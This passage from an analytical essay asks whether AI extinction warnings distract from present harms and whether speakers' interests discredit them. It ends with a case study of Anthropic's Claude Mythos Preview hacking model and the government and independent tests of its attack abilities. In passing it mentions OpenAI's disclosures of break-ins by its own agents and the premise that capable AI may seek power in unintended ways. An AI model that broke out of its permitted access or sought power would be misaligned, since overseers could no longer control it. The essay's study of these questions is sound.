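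Some readers have overstated the result. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study's title and Hoes's own announcement of it, which the post quotes, are just as sweeping. She is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

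A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, because a high rating for one doesn't limit the rating for the other. A committee with four hours for hearings can't spend all four on each, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two applicants. Institutions may therefore have to choose even if the public worries about both dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the experiments as evidence about individuals, but leaves open how warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

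### Hearings, headlines and grants

Most of the evidence about institutions comes from a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about existential risk. His analysis covers the months before and after the warnings of spring 2023.

He found little sign that the warnings had distracted US policymakers from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Between June and November that year, members of Congress introduced bills on present concerns such as workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. But bills are easy to introduce, and most never become law. A better example is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their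 consent.

Britain offers more support for the charge. At the 2023 summit, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that national laws and existing international talks were better suited to present harm. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias. The institute had limited staff, and it dropped a present harm to work on risks that ministers considered more serious. But ministers emphasised crime and national security, so extinction warnings may have had little to do with the decision.

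There is less evidence on news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi say that alarming coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, and they cite a study of British headlines. Someone would have to count stories about present harm over several years to find out whether those articles displaced them.

Grunewald used Google searches and Twitter followers instead, which measure the public's interest rather than what editors print. After the warnings, searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose, while searches for autonomous weapons fell. He then used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of general interest in AI. For most subjects, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. It was negative for copyright and positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The model assumes that no hidden cause affected both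 kinds of search, and he admits this is probably false.

Several critics of the warnings, including Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster around that time. But people who followed Bender to read her attacks on extinction warnings weren't necessarily paying more attention to bias.

Grunewald listed grants from two large American foundations to organisations that work on present harm. The table shows the Ford Foundation's grants to two organisations that received money before and after the warnings, with yearly averages calculated from the totals.

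| Recipient | 2021 grant | Per year | August 2023 grant | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $0.11 million | $1.33 million over 3 years | $0.44 million |
| DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $0.33 million | $1.10 million over 2 years | $0.55 million |

In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harm, so the extinction warnings did not cause an immediate collapse in funding for it. The warnings may have increased that funding, if foundations wanted to balance the new attention to extinction. But the announcement may also have had little to do with the warnings, because foundations take months to decide on grants and one of the ten, the Ford Foundation, already supported this kind of work. A better test would be a funder that had to choose between extinction risk and present harm.

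On this evidence, a large, general distraction effect looks unlikely, but smaller effects in particular institutions are possible. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the first few months after the warnings, and none of it reliably separates their effect from ChatGPT's.

### A study that could settle it

The best test would randomise warnings among people who have limited time or money to allocate. American state legislatures are suitable because they have many committees and keep public records. Researchers could proceed like this:

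1. Recruit several hundred committees that deal with technology, consumers or employment, and record how many hours each spent on present AI harm in the previous session.
2. Assign them at random to three groups. Scientists brief one group on extinction risk, another on present AI harm, and the third on a subject unrelated to AI.
3. Over the next two sessions, count the hours of hearings on present AI harm and the bills about it that committees approve. The people counting shouldn't know which briefing a committee received.
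4. State in advance how large a fall would count as distraction.

Suppose committees given the unrelated briefing then spend an average of ten hours on present harm. If those that heard about extinction spend seven, the warning took three hours away from present harm. If they spend twelve, it added two. If hours on present harm don't rise even in the group briefed on it, briefings may be too weak to change what committees do. Researchers should count hours rather than shares of time, because a committee that goes from ten hours on present harm to ten on each subject has halved present harm's share without spending less time on it.

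Researchers could also ask committee members what worries them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, so policymakers will answer such questions more than once. Comparing the members' answers with the hours their committees spend on hearings would show whether members can stay concerned about bias and still stop holding hearings on it.

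A foundation could run a similar experiment with grants by giving its reviewers a fixed sum and the same applications, and briefing a randomly chosen half of them on extinction. Researchers can't randomise news coverage, but big unrelated stories have a similar effect. A warning released on the day of an earthquake, for example, gets less coverage for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could compare coverage of present AI harm in the weeks after such warnings with coverage in the weeks after warnings released on quiet days.

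If these studies found a fall, they would show that warnings distract institutions, but not that any company wanted this. Showing intent would require evidence like the tobacco papers, such as an email in which an executive proposes talking about extinction to get a rule on discrimination dropped.

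## What a finding about interests does to the case for a claim

Suppose someone found an email in which an AI executive proposed talking about extinction to get a rule on discrimination dropped. People would have good reason to stop taking that company's word. Whether they should also worry less about AI depends on why they were worried. Anyone who believed the warning only because the company issued it would no longer have a reason to believe it. But the executive's dishonesty wouldn't make any of Joseph Carlsmith's premises less likely, so someone who had worked through them and found them convincing would have little reason to change their mind.

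A finding about a speaker's interests can therefore take the place of a rebuttal when the speaker's word is the only reason given for the claim. The 22-word extinction statement is close to this case, since it has many signatures but no premises. If a friend cites Sam Altman's signature as the reason to believe AI could kill everyone, it is fair to answer that his signature is weak evidence. That answer would not work against Carlsmith, who gives premises for his claim.

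### When the origin of a belief counts against it

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false by its origin alone. A standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a poor source of information about molecules, but later X-ray measurements confirmed that benzene is a ring.

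Still, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you believe this and then learn that somebody once slipped you the pill, Joyce thinks you should stop being confident until you have checked, because the pill would have given you the belief whatever happened at Waterloo. The belief is still true, and a history book would give you a proper reason to hold it.

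Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Guy Kahane set out the general form in 2011, roughly as follows:

1. A certain process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. The process is "off-track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth and would tend to produce the belief either way.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified, unless they have other reasons for it.

Joyce and Sharon Street applied such arguments to morality. They argue that natural selection gave people whichever moral beliefs helped their ancestors survive and raise children, whether or not there were any moral truths. Critics worry that the same reasoning would discredit eyesight, which natural selection also produced. But people who saw lions where there were lions lived longer, so eyesight is on-track. A debunker therefore has to argue for the second premise in each case, and can't just point to an unflattering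 cause.

A company that pays an engineer to test its models gives her a motive to report favourably on them, but also the chance to see how they fail. Her salary may therefore make her reports both less honest and better informed.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, his word for information that weakens a reason for believing something. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but you can no longer tell from how it looks. If the decorator tells you that she painted it white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the wall isn't red. A finding about interests is nearly always an undercutting defeater, which weakens a reason for believing a claim without giving a reason to think the claim is false.

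An ordinary rebuttal can also undercut a claim, removing support for it without showing that it is false. David Thorstad argues that defenders of the extinction argument haven't supported their claims about power-seeking, which is different from arguing that AI is safe. But his criticism addresses an argument that anyone can read, whereas a finding about interests weakens only the reason to take somebody's word for a claim.

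A speaker's motives can still matter after the speaker has given an argument. Someone selling a car may truthfully describe its new tyres and say nothing about the gearbox. So a listener who has checked every premise should also look for evidence that an interested speaker may have left out.

### How far a motive can lower belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.30 before hearing any warning, and that a speaker would warn with probability 0.9 if the claim were true. After the warning, the listener's probability should be

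P(true | warning) = (0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × f),

where f is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the claim were false. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, 300 true and 700 false. A disinterested speaker, with f at 0.1, gives 270 true warnings and 70 false ones, so 270 of 340 warnings are right, or 79 percent. An interested speaker, with f at 0.8, gives the same 270 true warnings but 560 false ones, so only 270 of 830 are right, or 33 percent. In the last row of the table, the speaker is also less likely to warn when the claim is true.

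| Speaker | Warns if true | Warns if false | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Equally likely to be disinterested or interested | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Interested | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Warns equally often either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Likelier to warn when the claim is false | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

A listener who trusted the speaker and then learns of the interest should lower their probability for the claim from 0.79 to 0.33. That is still slightly above the 0.30 they started with, though the drop can easily feel like evidence that the claim is false. A motive can remove the support that testimony gave a claim, but it pushes belief below the starting point only if the speaker is more likely to warn when the claim is false than when it is true.

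A company that knew its product was deadly might keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, while a company with a harmless product might feel free to boast about how dangerous it was. A critic who treats a warning as evidence of safety would have to show that AI companies behave this way. OpenAI's disclosures about break-ins by its own agents are some evidence that they don't, or at least that they can't always keep real dangers quiet.

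The arithmetic also shows what happens when several people warn. If their judgements are independent, it takes about 19 of the interested speakers in the table to raise belief as much as one disinterested speaker does. If one speaker of each kind signs a statement, belief rises to 0.81. Without the interested one it would be 0.79. A critic who explains away the company heads' signatures has therefore done little to the weight of the others. (Real signatories read and persuade one another, so their judgements aren't independent, and a long list of names is worth less than it looks.)

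Disinterested people also make mistakes, and f has to include these. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about superintelligence, so a sincere expert might warn with probability 0.5 even if the danger were unreal. The warning would then raise belief in the danger only to 0.44, and learning that the expert was interested after all would lower it to 0.33. A finding about interests therefore lowers belief less when the expert's warning would have been weak evidence anyway.

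### What sponsors do to medical trials

In medicine, researchers can measure how results vary with funding, because they test many drugs in similar ways and most reports name the funder. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials with and without industry funding, and its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier edition, which covered 48 papers. In that edition, industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a drug or device worked and to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.

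*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 percent) favoured the sponsor's product, as did 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80 percent). Both figures may be higher than for trials in general, because doctors probably cite successes more often than failures. Both groups also had at least some industry funding.

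A reader who expects a favourable result 92 percent of the time can't learn much from getting one. That result can raise their confidence that the drug works by a factor of at most 1/0.92, for example from 60 to 65 percent. They also can't tell from the 92 percent rate how much of it is due to bias. Companies can compare their drug with a weak rival or leave a failed trial unpublished, but they also prefer to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

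A sponsor's funding does not make a particular result false either. Pfizer and BioNTech paid for the 2020 trial that found their coronavirus vaccine 95 percent effective. Israeli researchers then compared about 600,000 vaccinated people with as many unvaccinated people and found the vaccine 94 percent effective against symptomatic illness.

These figures don't transfer easily to extinction warnings, because nobody has thousands of warnings with known outcomes, half of them from people with nothing to gain. The bias may also run in the opposite direction. Drug companies' studies lean towards concluding that the product works, and the closest match in AI is a developer's claim that its model is capable or its safeguards are sound. A developer who says its technology could kill everyone is more like a drug company announcing a fatal side effect, unless customers hear the warning as a boast,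 as Ryan Calo thinks they do.

### Why listeners still need to ask who benefits

Most people will never work through Carlsmith's premises. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what third parties say about their competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Several of these give little help with extinction warnings, because the arguments are long, the leading experts disagree, and nobody has a track record on the main claim. Interests therefore deserve more weight here than they would in a dispute about earthquakes.

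Expert readers also depend on testimony. Carlsmith's premises concern systems that nobody has built, so he had to estimate the probability of each premise by judgement, and he doubled his overall figure within a year. Readers can follow each step of his reasoning, but if they use his numbers they are relying on his judgement.

A legislator who hears fifty warnings a month can't study them all, and it is sensible to be slower to act on those from people who would profit. But the size of the danger also affects which warnings deserve study. Even if a speaker's word provides no evidence, a listener who independently puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent has enough reason to look into it.

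The best reason for studying interests is that they affect which evidence exists. The tobacco industry's research council, for example, paid for good papers on subjects that posed no threat to cigarette sales. In AI, companies decide which tests to run on unreleased models and which results to publish, and donors help decide which questions attract young researchers. Someone who fairly assesses every published argument may still be seeing a lopsided selection. Studying interests can reveal such an imbalance, which a rebuttal of one premise would miss, but somebody must do the missing research to learn whether it would have changed the conclusion.

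### Warnings without their interested speakers

Defenders of the warnings can reply that anyone can restate the argument anonymously. If someone prints Carlsmith's premises without his name, his employer or the names of the people who cite him, a critic has to say which premise is doubtful. This reply works well for the logic of the argument but less well for the numbers, for the reason above.

Defenders also point to people who gave something up in order to warn. Similarly, American judges can admit an absent person's remark as evidence if it was so damaging to that person that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Geoffrey Hinton gave up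 less, since he was 75 and already rich when he left Google. Such sacrifices are good evidence that people believe their own warnings, but they don't make an honest mistake less likely.

The symmetry principle requires that the same analysis apply to the critics. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, applies it to science studies. He complains that scholars such as Sheila Jasanoff cast doubt on scientists' authority by saying it serves other interests, but take their own assertions for granted, and he asks what aims those assertions serve. The question is fair, but asking it doesn't refute Jasanoff's claims, just as it wouldn't refute a physicist's.

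The same calculation applies to denials. If an investor would call the danger imaginary whether or not it was, his denial should barely lower anyone's belief. A listener who discounts both the executive's warning and the investor's denial ends up close to their starting estimate of 0.30, and has to examine the argument or find a better source. If the listener discounted only one of them, the estimate would change because of whom the listener chose to suspect.

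### The TESCREAL genealogy

The best-known genealogical criticism of the AI companies is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They ask why so many people want to build AGI, and trace the goal to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), Gebru and Torres read the leading figures' own writings, reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

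Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* traces those ideologies back to eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Julian Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, wrote in 1957 that humanity could transcend itself, and called the idea transhumanism. Extropians organised the first modern transhumanist group in 1988. The later movements shared members and donors with the earlier ones, and some of these people helped to start or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gebru and Torres conclude that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also argue that the movement uses "the language of 'safety'" to evade accountability.

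Their main target is the goal of building AGI, and a reader who takes the paper as proof that extinction warnings are false goes beyond its argument. Kahane's two premises can still help assess whether the genealogy could debunk the warnings.

The causal premise is partly right. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and many early AI safety researchers were transhumanists. But shared donors and friends are weak evidence of shared beliefs, and these ties are easy to overcount. For example, Globaia's funding list puts $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy next to the name of Elon Musk's company xAI, but according to the note underneath, the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

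The bundle also contains people who disagree about extinction. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI development, while Marc Andreessen wants them not to interfere. Torres has replied that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical", and both may well hope to spread through space. But a shared ancestry can't explain why one camp warns of extinction and the other ridicules the idea. Nor can it explain why Alan Turing suggested, six years before Huxley's essay, that machines might take control.

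To support the second premise, a critic has to explain how eugenics would lead people to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous. The best candidate is the preoccupation with IQ, which Gebru and Torres trace to the first eugenicists. People who think intelligence explains who succeeds in life may too readily assume that a smarter machine would defeat everyone else. This is a good reason to distrust that assumption. Carlsmith, however, writes about machines that are better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, without mentioning IQ. A critic can ask directly whether those skills would be enough to overpower armies and governments.

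A genealogy is more damaging to a value judgement than to an empirical claim, because there is often no experiment that could check the judgement. If someone says that the chance of a glorious posthuman future justifies gambling with the lives of everyone today, it is relevant that earlier enthusiasts for improving the species sterilised people they considered unfit. That history should make listeners ask who would decide which lives count and who would bear the risk.

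Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a bridge or a translation program against the job it is supposed to do. According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety" because they have no specific application. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta offered in 2022 for tasks such as summarising papers and solving maths problems. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce nonsense that sounded authoritative.

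"Cannot" is a little strong, since evaluators do test general models for particular abilities, such as hacking. But no evaluator can list everything people will do with such a model, and a reader can judge this point without knowing about Galton. If Gebru and Torres are right, the extinction argument gets stronger, because one of Carlsmith's premises is that it will be hard to build capable systems that never seek power in unintended ways. It would be harder still if nobody could test for such behaviour. Gebru, Torres and Yudkowsky also agree on the narrow point that companies should not build AGI now.

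### Latour's second thoughts

In 2003 Bruno Latour, one of the founders of science studies, publicly asked whether the field had taught people the wrong lesson. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004) begins with Frank Luntz, a strategist who advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty lies behind scientific facts. He had wanted to free the public from claims accepted as fact too early, and now saw similar reasoning used to resist facts that could save lives.

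Latour also saw a resemblance between conspiracy theories and a popularised kind of social criticism. In both, people start by disbelieving what others say, assuming that it hides their real motives, and then explain events as the work of powerful hidden agents, though academics name capitalism or discourse and conspiracy theorists name greedy individuals. He called the theories an absurd deformation of his colleagues' arguments, but added that "these are our weapons nonetheless".

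Latour argues that critics make two moves and never apply both to the same thing. When critics dislike a belief, they call its object a blank screen onto which believers project their wishes. They then explain the believers' behaviour by solid facts, such as economic forces or genes, without asking how anyone established those facts. They exempt the things they cherish from both moves. In the AI dispute, a critic might describe superintelligence as a fantasy of rich men and then treat the profit motive as a fact that needs no evidence. Latour would ask the critic to examine both with the same care.

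He estimates that about 90 percent of criticism fits his diagrams, but he offers no sample, and few readers will recognise their own work in them. His climate example also differs from AI. By 2003 scientists had decades of measurements showing that the planet was warming, and Luntz wanted voters to overlook them. Experts do disagree about extinction from AI, so a critic who says so isn't doing what Luntz did.

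Latour wanted a critic to be someone who "assembles" instead of debunking. He meant that the critic should trace everything and everyone needed to make a fact hold, because constructed things are fragile and need care. For an extinction warning, this could mean collecting the experiments, machines, institutions and people on which each premise depends, including those that count against it. This is useful, but Latour gives no rule for deciding when the collection is good enough to act on. *Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, a reply from discourse research, the study of how talk and writing shape what people treat as real, defends criticism and argues that it still needs precise empirical work. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a critic who carefully traces a lobbyist's money is being as empirical as Latour wanted.

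### Judging what people know

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans divide the field's history into waves. In the first, which lasted until the 1960s, most social scientists assumed that scientists should advise and the public should listen. Researchers in the second wave, which includes the strong programme, showed that experiments and theories alone don't settle scientific disputes, and that people other than certified experts have useful knowledge. This justified consulting more people but gave no reason to limit who was consulted. Collins and Evans call this the problem of extension, and propose a third wave that treats expertise as something real that people can have or lack.

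Collins and Evans had a practical reason. The second wave could identify the experts in a dispute only once everybody knew whose claims had won. But politicians usually have to decide before scientists agree, so someone has to say in advance whose opinion is worth more. They set aside whether scientists are trustworthy and ask what the scientists know from experience. In the calculation above, knowledge and honesty both lower the chance of a false warning, so an analyst who studies only motives leaves out the effect of knowledge.

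Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the research, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it competently with those who do. Neither requires a university degree. They cite Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, where radioactive fallout from Chernobyl landed in 1986. Government scientists planned to test a treatment on sheep in fenced plots. The farmers told them that hill sheep don't thrive in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" for this because the farmers were experts on hill sheep, unlike people who had never kept sheep.

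For AI, this suggests asking different people about different premises. Engineers who train models are well placed to judge how fast abilities are improving. Researchers who try to make models deceive or disobey in tests know the most about unintended behaviour, and people who defend computer networks or plan for war can say what it would take to overpower a state. Hinton's and Yann LeCun's expertise in neural networks covers only part of this. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, so even the best experts would be extrapolating.

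In a later *Nature* essay that AIDSTruth reproduces, Collins gives an example of what can happen when doubt replaces judgement. Thabo Mbeki, as South Africa's president, said that nobody had proved that antiretroviral drugs prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and that some scientists considered the drugs poisonous. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that South Africa's delay in providing the drugs led to more than 330,000 deaths. Collins grants that Mbeki was right in logic but says he was wrong for all practical purposes. He writes that showing a claim is open to doubt isn't enough to decide what to do.

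That lesson counts against a critic who stops after showing that a warning is uncertain or that its speaker has a motive. It doesn't automatically favour the people who warn about AI, because Mbeki's critics could cite clinical trials and those who warn of extinction have nothing comparable.

Collins and Evans expected their paper to be a small addition to the field, but Collins (2011) recalls in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that it met a great deal of opposition. *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (Jasanoff, 2003) was one of the replies, and Wynne wrote another. Both objected that Collins and Evans took the question for granted and asked only who was qualified to answer it. They thought the public should take part because experts' questions already contain choices about what matters, and citizens are entitled to challenge those choices.

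This is a good objection, and Collins and Evans can accept much of it, since they want to separate expertise from political rights. Whether a model is likely to deceive its testers is a question for people who have studied models, but a neural network researcher has one vote, like anybody else, on whether a company may expose everyone else to that risk and for what benefit.

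## A full analysis of one warning: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not make it generally available because it was so good at hacking. This was not an extinction warning, but critics explained it the way they explain extinction warnings, as fear that benefits the company. Outsiders have since tested the model, so we can check that explanation against their results.

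### What Anthropic announced

Fortune had already reported in March, after a data leak, that the model existed. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

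Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software first. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said it was hurrying because other developers would soon have similar models and might not be careful with them. It also wrote that it eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models of this class, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs.

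Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* summarised the claim as "too dangerous to release publicly", and reported that security experts took the model's abilities seriously but didn't all believe the most alarming claims. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and noted that its safety policy hadn't required it to withhold the model. But it also found it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. An analyst has to decide which of these statements to explain, because someone could believe that Mythos was too dangerous to release without sharing Anthropic's alarm about superhuman systems.

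### Fear as a sales technique

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains the announcement as marketing by "fear, uncertainty and doubt". The engineer Gene Amdahl coined this phrase in the 1970s to describe how IBM's salespeople put customers off his company's computers. The owners of DR-DOS, a rival to Microsoft's operating system, later accused Microsoft of the same tactic, and Microsoft settled for an estimated $275 million. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies now spread fear about their own products, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it withheld its GPT-2 model. He thinks they want to look like the only ones who can be trusted to build and even regulate the technology.

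IBM profited because customers who were afraid of Amdahl's computers bought IBM's. Fear of Mythos Preview doesn't lead to sales as directly. Kherroubi Garcia suggests that it leads to public trust instead, but gives no evidence that people came to trust Anthropic more. In internal memos, Microsoft executives admitted that DR-DOS was better, but no comparable document about Mythos Preview is public. And if Anthropic wants to seem uniquely trustworthy, it is odd that it shared the model with Google, a competitor as well as an investor, and suggested that an independent body might take over such projects.

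Kherroubi Garcia published his column on 8 June. By then a British government institute had twice published test results for the model, but he doesn't discuss them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also suspected a commercial motive. She told Mashable that Anthropic had released a "marketing post" in vague language, which raised the question of whether it wanted more investment. According to Maxim AI's *The Receipts Are Real, but So Is the Playbook*, she also pointed to missing evidence, asking how the model compared with existing security tools, how often it raised false alarms and how much people had helped it. These would be good questions even if Anthropic had no commercial motive.

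### Newport's dilemma

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls such warnings "doom trolling". He made his main argument in June 2026, in response to an Anthropic report about AI that improves itself. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* presents the companies with a dilemma:

1. If they truly believe that their products might cause widespread harm, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else.
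2. If they don't really believe that such harm is likely, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Either way, they are behaving badly. The argument is about their conduct, so even if it succeeds, the warnings could be true.

The two cases overlap, because Newport writes "might" in the first and "likely" in the second. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent thinks its products might cause one but doesn't think this likely, so it falls under both cases without being certain of disaster or lying about it.

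Newport's dilemma also leaves out the case of a company that believes its warning and expects its rivals to continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a company estimates a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it keeps building and a 12 percent risk if it stops and leaves the lead to less careful competitors. By its own estimate, stopping would put everyone in more danger. But if its presence makes the others hurry, and this raises the risk of continuing to 14 percent, it should stop.

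Newport mocks this defence. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing while "less cautious" car makers exist. In PBS's June interview *Doom Trolling* (2026), he added that no principle of product safety lets a company sell something harmful because another country sells it too. This is a strong reply for trucks, since Ford can protect its customers by halting sales, whatever its rivals do. It is weaker for a technology that can harm people who never bought it, because one company's halt doesn't protect them from a rival's model.

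The defence is also convenient. An arms dealer could use it too, so a company that relies on it should have to show that its presence reduces the danger. Anthropic was right to expect competition in hacking. In July the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. This competition doesn't justify building Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's own progress may have encouraged others to follow.

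By September, Newport had moved towards the sincere explanation. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that the more he talked to people connected with the companies, the more he came to think that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. He still thinks the companies can't build superintelligence. If he is right on both points, they are sincere but mistaken, and outsiders have good reason to restrain them without having to prove that anyone is cynical.

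### What each explanation predicted

The table compares what one would expect if the April announcement was empty marketing with what one would expect if Anthropic believed it and thought rivals would catch up.

| | Empty marketing | Belief, with rivals continuing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Little gain over earlier models | A clear gain, which rivals soon approach | A clear gain in exploiting flaws, an uncertain one in finding them; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as an early version on one test |
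| Access | Famous customers, but no independent testers | People who defend important software, and independent testers | Famous companies, software maintainers and a government institute |
| Sale of a similar model | As soon as it pays, with or without safeguards | Once safeguards seem good enough | After nine weeks, with safeguards |

A company can also advertise an ability that its product really has. We would expect the same test results whether the announcement was honest advertising or Anthropic was worried. The tests can therefore show whether Anthropic exaggerated, but not why it made the announcement.

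### What the testers found

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had access to the model and had run similar tests on earlier ones. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos Moment* that the institute's task was to assess whether the model was a real step forward, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* came out in April, within about a week of the announcement. The main test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded at 73 percent of separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before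 April 2025. It failed a second simulation that included industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery.

In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would show a gap as large as 3 against 6 by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

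The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. The version Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good, but according to Epoch AI they were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

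Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for much of the searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's hacking abilities were not just hype.

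These results can test Newport's claim that Mythos was only an incremental advance. In April, Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* called a rise from 66.6 to 83.1 percent on one benchmark "solid incremental progress", though the same rise means that the model failed about half as many tasks as before. In the PBS interview, he said that Mythos was not a revolutionary jump at either finding flaws or exploiting them. He may have been right about finding them, but evidence that Epoch AI had published two weeks before the interview was against him on exploiting them.

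The marketing explanation also fits badly with what the industry told legislators. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from a body that represents Anthropic and other developers, says the hacking abilities of current models follow a long-standing trend, with no unexpected jump. The government's testers found a larger break with that trend. An analyst could attribute the testimony to the industry's interest in calming legislators, but would then be using self-interest to explain both alarm and reassurance.

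### A similar model goes on sale

On 9 June, the day after Kherroubi Garcia's column, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

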